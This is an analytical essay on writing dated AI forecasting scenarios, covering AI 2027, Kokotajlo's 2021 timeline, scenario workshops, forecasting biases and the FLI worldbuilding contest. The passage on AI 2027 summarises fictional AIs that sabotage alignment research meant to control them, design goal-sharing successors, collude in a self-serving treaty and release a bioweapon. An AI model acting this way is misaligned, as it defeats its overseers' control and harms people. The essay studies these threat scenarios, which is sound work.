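# Year-by-year timelines as a method for writing AI scenarios

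## What a dated scenario is and what the dates are for

A dated scenario is a story of one possible future in which every step has a date, from the present to an end point. People who study artificial intelligence write them to work out how the technology might develop and how companies and governments would respond. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. In its entry for early 2026, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its own AI to improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone. That makes the AI worth stealing, because a rival with a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could speed up its own research by nearly as much. By mid-2026, Chinese intelligence agencies are planning the theft. They may get only one attempt, so they have to choose between taking the current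 model and waiting for a better one, and risking that OpenBrain tightens its security first. The dates in the scenario give them only a few months to prepare.

### Forecasts, end states and undated stories

An ordinary probability forecast also has a date. A forecaster might give a 20% chance that some event happens before the end of 2027, and anyone can score that forecast once the date has passed. But the forecaster doesn't have to say how the event would happen or what would follow from it, or check that the forecast is consistent with their answers to other questions.

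Governments often prefer a set of contrasting end states. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible worlds in 2030, ranging from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI adds little to growth, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive work and has concealed goals of its own. The office built them by combining six uncertainties, each on a scale from 1 to 5: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces and how far nations cooperate. For the first edition, drawn up in 2023, the office used five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted to narrow the remaining 13 to five.

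The scenarios do include a few dates, such as the 2028 market correction in "Slow Burn" that ruins many start-ups and leads the top developers to focus on selling the models they already have. But the office chose to describe outcomes by 2030, reasoning that an account of successive models would soon be out of date. It also left out any estimate of how likely each future is, and any action by the UK government, so that departments could test their own policies against the scenarios. The design is sensible for that purpose, because a department that wants to know whether its plan would work in both mass unemployment and a slump needs more than one timeline. However, the scenarios don't explain much about how 2027 leads to 2028.

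Some stories about AI put events in order but don't date them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote several, among them *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which society handles AI more competently than he expects and things still turn out worse. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on each of these counts, which tells readers roughly how far it is from his best guess. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) thought Christiano's stories were close to what was needed, but complained that they had no dates, no durations and hardly any numbers. Without durations, readers can't tell whether a government in the story had a week to react or five years.

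### The Vignettes Workshop

Kokotajlo wrote that essay for the Vignettes Workshop, which he and Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran online on 25 and 26 June 2021. They used "vignette" to mean a short, concrete future history. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) planned for people to write future histories, read one another's, criticise the implausible parts, revise and repeat. As sample objections, he asked whether the US government wouldn't do something at that point in the story, and why and how twenty nations would promise one another not to build a certain kind of AI. Participants didn't need literary talent and could come just to criticise.

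AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) later added a stopping rule to the procedure: revision ends when the objections about realism subside. The group especially wanted to test stories of human extinction and proposals for a safe outcome, so both pessimists and optimists were expected to write a story for the others. The rule depends on the critics, because people who share a blind spot will stop objecting too early.

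Kokotajlo also quotes a standing request from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, for a trajectory that is "really specific about what the world GDP is" in every year up to an intelligence explosion, when AI improves itself at runaway speed. Shlegeris said he could not write even one that held together, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff. Takeoff is the stretch from AI that automates AI research or coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly everything intellectual. A takeoff of a few weeks is easier to write because the years before it can look much like the present, whereas for a decade-long takeoff the writer has to say how large the economy is in year four and what that does to investment in year five. *What 2026 looks like* only partly meets the request. In it, AI's effect on GDP is too small to detect in 2024, and world growth has still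 not accelerated in 2026.

### The case for dating each step

Authors usually start with an ending in mind and arrange events to reach it. Kokotajlo argued that real events unfold from past to future, and not to entertain anyone or prove a point. He therefore wrote one year, took it as given and wrote the next, and the *AI 2027* team worked in much the same way. A writer using dates can still choose a catastrophe or a utopia for 2035 and fill in the years to suit, as some exercises openly do, but dates make contrived events harder to hide. If the ending needs a treaty, governments have to sign it in a particular month, and readers can see if those governments wanted something quite different the month before.

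*AI 2027* has such a gap. Lifland told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2026), in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he and his coauthors wanted a hopeful ending that would still work if a pause of two or three months was too short to make the AI safe. They tried for a while but could not write one that seemed realistic, because they could not make the geopolitics of a longer pause believable. In the hopeful ending they published, the short pause is enough, and Lifland agreed that humanity gets luckier there than it should. A long pause may be close to impossible, or the writers may have failed to think of a way it could happen. Kokotajlo admitted that at numerous points in his 2021 essay he kept a step he found implausible because he could think of nothing better. A gap in a scenario is therefore evidence about the world only to the extent that its writers know the world well.

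Dated stories also help people who argue in abstractions. Terms such as "slow takeoff" or "multipolar world" (one with several rival AI powers) let people talk past each other, Kokotajlo said in an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Two people who each point to a story can see where the stories differ. Kokotajlo believed that many readers of his own essay thought AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) was twenty or more years off and still found his version of 2026 about right. He thought those views were hard to combine, since the AI he described for 2026 was already close to speeding up AI research, and in his unfinished draft for 2027 AI takes over. He asked such readers to name the ability that was still missing. The concrete detail had not exposed the conflict by itself, but once he pointed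 it out, the two sides had something specific to disagree about.

Writing a scenario can also raise questions that the author had not thought of. Kokotajlo told Collier that he thought about how chatbots would come to discuss their own feelings only when he reached that part of his story. By 2026 in the story, hundreds of millions of people were talking regularly to chatbots, and some of them would surely ask what it was like to be one. He then had to work out how the chatbots would answer. Training reinforces the replies that people like. Replies that contradict one another embarrass the company, so training pushes towards a consistent account. If a reply offends some group, there is an outcry and the company adjusts the training again. A flat statement that neural networks have no feelings bores users, and many of them do not believe it. The chatbots in the story therefore end up speaking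 of pain, pleasure and an unjust status quo, and Kokotajlo leaves open whether they feel anything. He called this "chatbot class consciousness", after Marx, and published it more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

Companies started with flat denials and did not keep to them, as Kokotajlo had guessed, but his answer was wrong about what followed, because they then took different approaches. Anthropic wrote a constitution to shape the character of its model Claude, while OpenAI leaned towards presenting its model as a tool. Collier objected that the makers of Claude and of xAI's Grok had chosen those personalities out of conviction, not because of market pressure, and Kokotajlo conceded that he had probably given market forces too much weight. The example still supports the method, because it led him in 2021 to a good question that most people had not considered.

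Lastly, a dated claim can be publicly proved wrong. *AI 2027* said it was taking that risk so that people could judge "years later who was right", and it offered prizes for rival scenarios. In 2021 Kokotajlo had challenged anyone who later held his errors against him to produce their own story, written in 2021, that was as detailed as his and more accurate. That challenge is fair to someone who wrote a rival scenario, but less fair to someone who thought at the time that the future was too uncertain for such stories. A date alone also doesn't make a claim checkable. Kokotajlo had written that new factories would start to relieve the chip shortage in 2024. He told Collier that he had overestimated how fast they would arrive, but that his predictions were not quantitative enough for anyone to judge by how much.

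### Does every added detail make the story less likely?

A scenario can be unlikely as a whole even when each step is likely. Suppose it has ten steps, each 80% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. With steps at 90% it is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. Real scenarios have many more than ten steps, and their writers consider some of those steps unlikely. The *AI 2027* team had to give its AIs a particular set of goals, and Lifland recalled thinking the chosen set was perhaps 10% or 20% likely. On that estimate, the whole scenario can be at most 20% likely, however likely the rest is.

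Readers tend to find a scenario more probable when it has more detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. People judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, which is impossible because every case of both is also a case of the one. In their most famous problem, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about social justice. Most people ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller" because the fuller description sounded more like her.

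The same thing happened with predictions. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. Students made the same mistake when estimating the chance of a flood that would drown more than a thousand people. They put it at 2.2% for anywhere in North America, and at 3.1% when the question specified an earthquake in California as the cause.

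Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people naturally consider how likely an effect is given its cause, and let that higher figure raise their estimate of the chance that both happen. Each entry in a dated scenario supplies a plausible cause for the next, so the care that makes the scenario well reasoned also makes it feel more likely than it is. The choice of ending is biased too, because people overrate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, compared with an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. AI progress might stall because of a war, a chip shortage, a financial crash or something duller, but none of these is as gripping as uninterrupted progress to superintelligence. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, invites readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds.

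The 11%, however, applies only to one exact path, and other paths may lead to the same outcome. If the Chinese theft happens six months late, the scenario is wrong, but its ending may still be right. A low probability also doesn't show that a scenario is worse than its rivals, because any future described in this much detail, including the one that actually happens, would have looked improbable beforehand. The fair comparison is with another scenario of equal detail. Kokotajlo applied this standard to his own scenario in 2021, when he said he knew of no alternative that was as detailed and clearly more plausible.

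Lifland pointed out that choosing the most likely event at every step does not fix the method either. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something wild happens. The best guess for any given month is that nothing wild happens, so a writer who always follows the best guess leaves such events out, even though the chance of going five years without one is only about 16%. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably had too few wild events, though he recognized that any particular one would have been very unlikely and would have given critics an easy target.

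Many readers felt that *AI 2027* read like science fiction, as Collier did about parts of it, and she asked Kokotajlo why anyone should trust it. He did not defend the details. He said a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims, and he encouraged everyone to make traditional forecasts, which he meant the story to complement.

That is a good answer for people who write scenarios or argue over drafts. They find the gaps and the unexpected questions, and they can put probabilities on the parts separately, as the *AI 2027* team did in its supplements on timelines and takeoff. It is a weaker answer for someone who reads only the finished text. Lifland told Filan that the team also wanted to reach a wide audience, because a scenario feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. A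 reader who finds the result convincing may be responding to the same thing that misled the forecasters in Istanbul. Although the scenario had linked to the separate forecasts since publication, in November 2025 the team added a note near the top "to prevent misunderstandings". It explained that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and that their median years, by which AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

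## Writing forward from the present, one period at a time

Kokotajlo's year-by-year method is a kind of forward writing, in which the author doesn't choose the ending in advance. He used it alone in 2021 and with a team for *AI 2027*. Taken together, the two projects give roughly this procedure:

1. Describe the present and pick a few trends to extrapolate, such as the computing power that goes into training AI and what it costs. These trends are the skeleton of the story.
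2. Write the first period.
3. Treat it as fact and write the next one. Ask what each company, government and AI would do, given what it knows and wants at that date.
4. If a step seems weak and nothing better comes to mind, mark it and move on.
5. On reaching an ending, throw the draft away and start again from the present.
6. Find a point where events could easily have gone the other way, and write a second branch from there.
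7. Give the result to people who will attack it, and revise.

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote his timeline in a single pass, without branches. He posted it partly to get criticism that would help him write the years after 2026.

### *What 2026 looks like*, year by year

In the 2022 entry of *What 2026 looks like*, companies have replaced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with models of similar size that learn from images and video as well as text. Some of these are chatbots, which people pay for because they are fun, though intellectuals find them shallow. Programmers also begin to combine many calls to a model into a larger program, which Kokotajlo calls a bureaucracy. If told to buy a USB stick, such a program might compare prices and place the order. These programs aren't very useful yet, but expectations are rising.

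In 2023 companies act on those expectations. The largest models have about half a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Training each model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, takes a year and uses a significant share of Nvidia's chip output. Revenue covers the training costs within about a year, and investors pour money into start-ups whose products mostly don't work.

At that price it is hard to train much larger models, so in 2024 companies refine the ones they have, and the largest training run stays at about 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The hype fades because the promised assistants have not arrived. By 2025 engineers have turned to running models for longer before they answer, inside more elaborate bureaucracies, and to training the whole system by rewarding success. One such system plays Diplomacy, a board game of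 negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. In 2026 the same technique finally produces assistants that can do paid work, and both the hype and the chip shortage return.

Kokotajlo based many of these numbers on compute trends. He writes that a model that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 costs ten million in 2025. Better algorithms and data account for a factor of ten, and cheaper computing for another ten. He took these trends mostly from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but assumed that costs would fall about 50% faster than she expected and that companies would be willing to spend a bit less. Under these assumptions, a small company can't afford to train a leading model in 2023, but by 2025 it can afford a model that only a very large company could have afforded in 2020.

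Readers can also use numbers like these to catch mistakes. The biggest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023, and nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024. In 2025 the biggest models are "trillions of parameters big already", but the main text doesn't explain the growth.

The political predictions had much less support. In the scenario, the internet has split by 2026 into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Kokotajlo predicted this by extending trends he had noticed, without figures. When Katja Grace pointed out that he had probably exaggerated how many Americans get their news from social media, he kept the claim and added her correction beside it.

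The story ends in 2026. Kokotajlo's draft of 2027 included an AI takeover that he found difficult and confusing to write, so he posted the finished years first and never completed the rest. The takeover also came earlier than his median for AGI, which was about 2029 at the time. OpenAI hired him about a year later and, according to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the job limited what he could say in public.

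If a story reaches its endpoint two years earlier than its author forecast, either the forecast is too late or the story moves too fast. Kokotajlo stood by his draft because the trends he had based it on also supported the earlier date, and by the end of 2022 his median forecast had moved to 2027. But writing forward tends to produce stories that move too fast, for a reason unrelated to AI.

### What *AI 2027* added

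Work on the sequel began in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Lifland told Filan that he wrote most of the first version, with some help from Kokotajlo, and that Larsen joined about six months later. According to the website of *AI 2027*, the team wrote through to an ending, scrapped the draft and did it again. The foreword to the *AI 2027* PDF says they started over "many times".

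Redrafting lets writers fix an early entry when a later one shows it was wrong, but it also weakens one of the method's safeguards. Although the team was not aiming for any particular ending, by the second draft it knew how the first had ended, and that could easily have affected how it wrote the 2025 entry.

The team also worked out more of the numbers. Romeo Dean, who specialises in AI chips, made the compute forecast early, and it went into the story almost unchanged. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building data centres with the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Once they are running, it can train a model with 10²⁸ operations in 150 days, about 500 times what GPT-4 took. A reader can check that this is feasible. An H100 manages around 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 2.5 million of them would do about 3 × 10²⁸ in 150 days at full speed, and the training run needs only a third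 of that, a realistic fraction. Footnotes add forecasts that anyone can compare with actual results, such as a 65% score for mid-2025 agents on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks.

China's decision in mid-2026 shows how the team reasoned about actors. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary has always preferred factories to software, but the hawks in the party convince him that China can't ignore the race. He starts to nationalise AI research and builds a huge data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear plant. In the United States, OpenBrain brings the government in voluntarily, because officials would be angrier if they later found out it had hidden what its AI could do.

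The first entries cover four to six months each. From January 2027 each covers a single month, because by then AI is close to doing all of OpenBrain's coding, and research is moving much faster. The scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence in only about a year. Half-year entries would give governments two chances to react in that time.

The story branches in the autumn of 2027. OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and someone leaks the warnings to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the committee chooses to carry on. The AI designs successors that share its goals, and the company and the government come to rely on them for everything. In 2028 robots start building more robots, and the American and Chinese AIs arrange a treaty that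 serves their own interests. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee chooses a short pause, and OpenBrain switches to a safer design that turns out to work. The American AI then makes a deal with a Chinese AI that is still misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended.

The team wrote the race ending first and thought it more likely. Lifland said they added the slowdown ending partly out of worry that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, Max Harms called the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario and said that the slowdown contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". A second branch shows readers where the writers think the outcome could change, but it doesn't show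 that the two outcomes are about equally likely.

### Exercises, reviewers and bounties

In a tabletop exercise, people play the companies, governments and AIs and see what follows. About 25 of these exercises informed the scenario, according to its front page. The *About Us* page of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo founded to write the scenario, credits "more than a dozen" and elsewhere reports that the group has run over 30, which may include later ones. Each exercise lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included staff from AI companies and Congress.

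The exercises start in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The team chose that month because it was the last that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Until then, they thought, governments were unlikely to step in forcefully, and no company was likely to have good enough security to stop China. After that, they expected governments to consider extreme moves, so the exercises go in different directions from the same start. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few exercises end in a third world war. Most reach superintelligence.

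Readers should trust the scenario much less after April 2027, and both of its endings come after that. The exercises can help a writer find moves that one person would not have thought of. They can't show whether a superhuman coder will exist in April 2027, because every game begins with one. A congressional staffer playing the president also may not behave much like a president.

The team also sought out critics. Over 100 people gave feedback according to the front page, and hundreds reviewed the text according to the About page, where the names listed include Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current AI. The AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind about an important forecast enough that it would have written the scenario substantially differently, and $2,500 for writing a high-quality rival scenario.

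*AI 2027* also invited bets. Jan Kulveit bet that it would prove less accurate than the 2021 essay, standing to lose $800 or win $100, which only makes sense for someone at least 89% sure. But the *AI 2027* team found that most of the bets on offer depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, so it asked instead for conditional bets of the form "if there is an explosion, X will follow". Those are more useful for a scenario because they test the later steps separately from the date.

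Some of the best criticism came from asking what an actor would do. In the slowdown branch, OpenBrain catches its most advanced AI, Agent-4, working against it and cuts off the memory that its copies share. A reader, Wei Dai, asked why Agent-4 would let that happen, since it could presumably see the discussions coming. Kokotajlo had thought of this objection before publication and kept the scene anyway. He suggested that Agent-4 might be excellent at research but bad at office politics, or that the committee might decide out of its sight. Both explanations are possible but ad hoc, and he acknowledged that the objection might count against the whole slowdown ending.

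Dates make this sort of criticism easier to organise and help readers see exactly where a critic disagrees. Harms went through the scenario entry by entry. He fully agreed with the entries for mid-2025 and late 2026, doubted that China would have stolen the AI by February 2027, and thought September 2027 was too early for Agent-4.

A workshop that Lifland helped run in 2024 used a more formal version of this step. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (2024) describes how participants each wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, and reviewed one another's scenarios in groups of three. For each stage, reviewers considered what their median date for superintelligence would be if they had watched the scenario come true up to that point. They did the same for the chance of humanity losing control and the chance of a good future.

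Suppose the author's third stage has AI running whole companies, with superintelligence a year later, and the reviewer's answer is still fifteen years. The two then disagree about what follows from that stage, however unlikely the reviewer finds the stage itself. Almost all of the 23 people who returned the feedback survey thought the workshop was a good use of their time, though they generally valued the writing more than the discussion. Dean and a co-organiser later ran a version for Harvard students without these estimates and thought it was better. Asking for the estimates may be more suitable when a careful reviewer has a finished draft than when a group has only an afternoon.

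### Why a chain of likely steps comes out too early

Suppose a technology has to pass through three stages, one after another. Each takes 6 months with a probability of 50%, 12 months with 30% or 24 months with 20%, and how long one takes has no bearing on the others. A writer who picks the likeliest duration each time writes 6, 6 and 6, and finishes in 18 months. The actual chances are these:

| Total time | Chance | Chance of finishing by then |
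|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 24 months | 22.5% | 35.0% |
| 30 months | 13.5% | 48.5% |
| 36 months | 17.7% | 66.2% |
| 42 months | 18.0% | 84.2% |
| 48 months or more | 15.8% | 100% |

The median total is 36 months, twice as long as in the writer's story. Even the most likely total, 24 months, is longer than the story's. Surprises mostly cause delays because a stage can run a year and a half over its most likely length but can't finish more than six months under it.

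The gap shrinks if the stages tend to be fast or slow together. In the extreme case where all three always take the same time, the 18-month story has a 50% chance of being right. Lifland told Filan that he expects some of this correlation in AI. If full coding automation comes soon, that suggests it needed relatively little computing power and research, and the steps after it will probably need less too.

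Outside shocks can have the opposite effect. In one rival scenario, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest all slowed AI down. The *AI 2027* team replied with Lifland's earlier point about wild events, that a story built from best guesses leaves out every shock that has only a 30% chance. If three such shocks are independent, the chance of at least one is 66%. Harms compared the result to the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take. He predicted that readers would find *AI 2027* too fast in hindsight, because some unlikely event would have happened.

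When the team published AI 2027, it knew the scenario was faster than Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their April 2025 medians for AGI as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they started writing, but by publication 2027 was only his modal year, as the team explained in a November 2025 note. Alexander wrote at the time that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because it "would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one. Lifland agreed that moving everything to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

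The modal year is a defensible choice, but a poor one to put in a title without explanation, because most readers will assume it is the date by which the writers expect AGI. A writer who wants the story to reach AGI in the median year has to include an unlikely delay, such as a war or a crash, and accept that it will probably not be the one that happens.

### The model behind the date

*AI 2027* came with a forecast of when a company would have a superhuman coder. The pseudonymous physicist titotal went through the forecast's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) and concluded that the model was "pretty bad".

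Most of the argument concerned the simpler of the forecast's two methods, which extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take humans. The forecast started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

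If every doubling takes 4.5 months, ten doublings take 45 months and bring the horizon to 256 hours, about six weeks of full-time work. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon then becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. titotal pointed out that an AI with a horizon of a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon just as soon. Another critic, Peter Johnson, ran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved later, to 2035.

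The 10% therefore mattered a great deal, but the forecasters had entered it as a fixed number with no uncertainty. titotal also thought their reasons for it were weak. The forecasters had argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Another of their arguments implied slower growth, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

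In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project accepted several of the criticisms and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Fixing one bug titotal found pushed back the median for a superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections together moved Lifland's median under this method from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

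The AI Futures Project kept the superexponential curve and now thought it should have given it more than its original 45% weight. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a good argument that growth has to speed up eventually, but it gives little indication of whether that happens in 2027 or 2040, and the forecast date depends on that timing.

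They also disagreed about whether to publish such models. titotal declined to offer an alternative, expecting it to be shaky too, and advised people to make plans that would still work if they were badly wrong about AI. The team replied that people have to make decisions that depend on the date anyway, such as whether to start law school, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That is reasonable, as long as nobody mistakes the model for strong evidence. Corrections that move the answer by 27 months suggest that the model was too imprecise to distinguish 2027 from 2029.

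This damages the scenario itself less than it seems to, because its date did not come from this model. Kokotajlo's median was already 2027 in early 2024, before METR published its trend. He thought AI was good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. Lifland told Filan that the timelines forecast came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning.

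## Writing toward an end that is fixed in advance

A writer who starts with a fixed ending asks whether any believable path leads to it, rather than what would happen next. Futurists use a similar method called backcasting, in which they describe a future they want and work back to the steps that would produce it.

Fixing the end in advance matters most at steps that are hard to justify. If a writer working forward can't see why two governments would sign a treaty, the governments don't sign it and the story goes somewhere else. A writer who has promised a peaceful 2045 needs the treaty or a substitute, and will keep looking for a reason until they find one. The search can produce ideas that nobody would reach by following the most likely course, but the writer also has a motive to accept a poor reason.

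### The Worldbuilding Contest

In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks and benefits of powerful technologies, invited people to invent a plausible and hopeful future with AGI. The contest page, Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, sets out the ground rules:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing fast, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
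- The US, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players.
- The world has had no major war or other global catastrophe.
- The world is not dystopian, and the future looks bright.

Each entry needed a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one data point for every year. The institute gave "X invented" as a sample event and "GDP rises by 25%" as a sample data point. A complete timeline had 24 years, with at least 48 events and 24 data points. Entries with fewer than 23 years were at a disadvantage, and the institute disqualified any with fewer than 10. The cutoff was lenient, since a writer could skip 14 years, including the year AGI arrives, and still compete.

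Entrants also wrote two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in someone's life in 2045, and made an original piece of art, music, video or other non-text media. They then answered 14 prompts, nearly all in under 250 words each, on topics such as how their world had kept AGI safe, how it had avoided arms races, and how long its richest and poorest people lived.

In its launch post, the Future of Life Institute offered $20,000 to the winner and $10,000 to each of two runners-up. Five third-place entries would get $2,000 each and ten fourth-place entries $1,000 each, and the judges could add up to five more prizes. Prizes would increase with team size, doubling for a team of five. The contest drew 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries, and 20 teams became finalists.

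### Cause or mere sequence?

Seven Cambridge researchers shared second place. In their world, as CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes it, a giant AI system called Core Central sits under the Antarctic ice and directs lesser "cores" for continents and for fields such as health. (CSER is the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.) Two of the seven, John Burden and Henry Shevlin, explained the history in an episode of the podcast series Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* *A World*. Around the arrival of AGI it goes like this:

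- **Late 2020s onwards:** After several scares over runaway AI, funding for alignment research rises enormously.
- **2040:** AGI arrives. Its design follows the general wiring of the human brain, and researchers can analyse what it intends to do.
- **Soon after:** The AI creates a UN agency, in which about 10,000 people and parts of the AI itself watch the cores for misalignment.
- **2043:** Every government has built the system into its work.
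- **2045:** Countries are about to vote on merging into one.

Removing a step from the timeline shows whether the later ones depend on it. Without the scares, nobody has a new reason to fund alignment, so the scares are a real cause of the funding. The next link, from funding to alignment, is weaker. Money may well help, but the story depends on a method for reading an AI's intentions, and the team conceded that nobody yet has the technical details. The UN agency precedes the later steps without causing them. According to the team, the agency can keep an aligned system on course. But it can't have aligned the system in the first place, and governments would have reason to adopt the cores without it.

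The step to 2043 does have a mechanism. Countries that use the system live visibly better than their neighbours, so the neighbours join. This explains why countries join better than it explains why they join so fast. Every government signs up within three years of AGI, even though the team expected dictators to lose power under the new arrangement. Another finalist, Wagner in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, used a similar mechanism, in which reforms spread because countries compete for growth and each reform makes the next easier to pass. A self-reinforcing process like this is useful to a writer whose end date is fixed, because the writer can make it go as fast as the ending requires.

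*A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), a blog post, fills in all 24 years. In 2033 an AI convincingly passes the Turing test, meaning people can't tell it from a human in conversation. In 2034 an alliance of 90 democracies agrees to enforce a set of "Singularity Principles" against the accidental creation of dangerous AGI. In 2035 an AI's novel tops the bestseller list. In 2036 an AI's film wins Oscars, and the last major sceptic, a philosophy professor, accepts that AGI exists. By 2038 the AGI has raised its own IQ a hundredfold, and only 0.1% of people oppose it.

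The novel and the film could swap places in the timeline without changing anything else. No entry describes anyone building the AGI, so readers can't tell whether the rules of 2034 shaped it. The rules do have a distant cause. In 2023, riots over AI-driven fake news kill more than 10,000 people and draw attention to the principles.

Disasters in this timeline also tend to end in cooperation. After a cyberwar between Iran and Israel in 2024, countries promise to prevent a repeat. After another cyber battle in 2028, over Taiwan, they promise again, "more seriously than before". A writer working forward from the present would have to ask why the second promise should hold when the first didn't, but one who needs a cooperative 2045 can just assume that it does.

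### What yearly numbers force

Numbers are harder to fudge. If an entrant wants world output in 2045 to be ten times what it was in 2022, it has to grow by 10^(1/23) − 1, or about 10.5% a year, for 23 years. If the entrant instead keeps growth at an ordinary 3% until AGI arrives in 2040, output is only 70% higher by then than in 2022 and has to grow almost sixfold in the last five years. That takes about 42% a year, which doubles the economy roughly every two years.

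| Year | Output with steady growth (2022 = 100) | Output with 3% growth until 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 100 |
| 2030 | 223 | 127 |
| 2035 | 367 | 147 |
| 2040 | 606 | 170 |
| 2042 | 741 | 346 |
| 2045 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the first column, growth more than triples 18 years before AGI, so the writer has to find another cause for it. In the second, people have to build power stations, factories and robots at a speed no large economy has ever approached, while the great powers stay in balance. If two equal economies grow at 42% and 30% a year for five years, the first ends up about 55% larger than the second. At 3% and 2%, it ends up only 5% larger.

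This check works only when a writer gives the same quantity more than once. The contest let entrants choose a new quantity every year, but dw2 returned to several. The share of people living in full democracies rises from 9.2% in 2027 to 35.7% in 2032 and 100% in 2041. The last figure has to include China, but no event in the timeline makes China a democracy. The share of people who have arranged to have their bodies frozen after death rises from 1 in 100,000 in 2029 to 24% in 2036, although nobody revives even a frozen mammal until 2042. A reader could easily have missed both problems if the timeline had contained only events.

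### Do the rules assume away the hard part?

Several people who commented on the launch post thought the rules contradicted one another. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and a total transformation of the world at about the same time. On that view, no story can be plausible if AGI has existed for five years and the balance of power is still familiar. Another thought that even a slow takeoff would disrupt geopolitics. If they are right, people entering the contest had to assume that somebody had solved the hardest problem and then describe life afterward.

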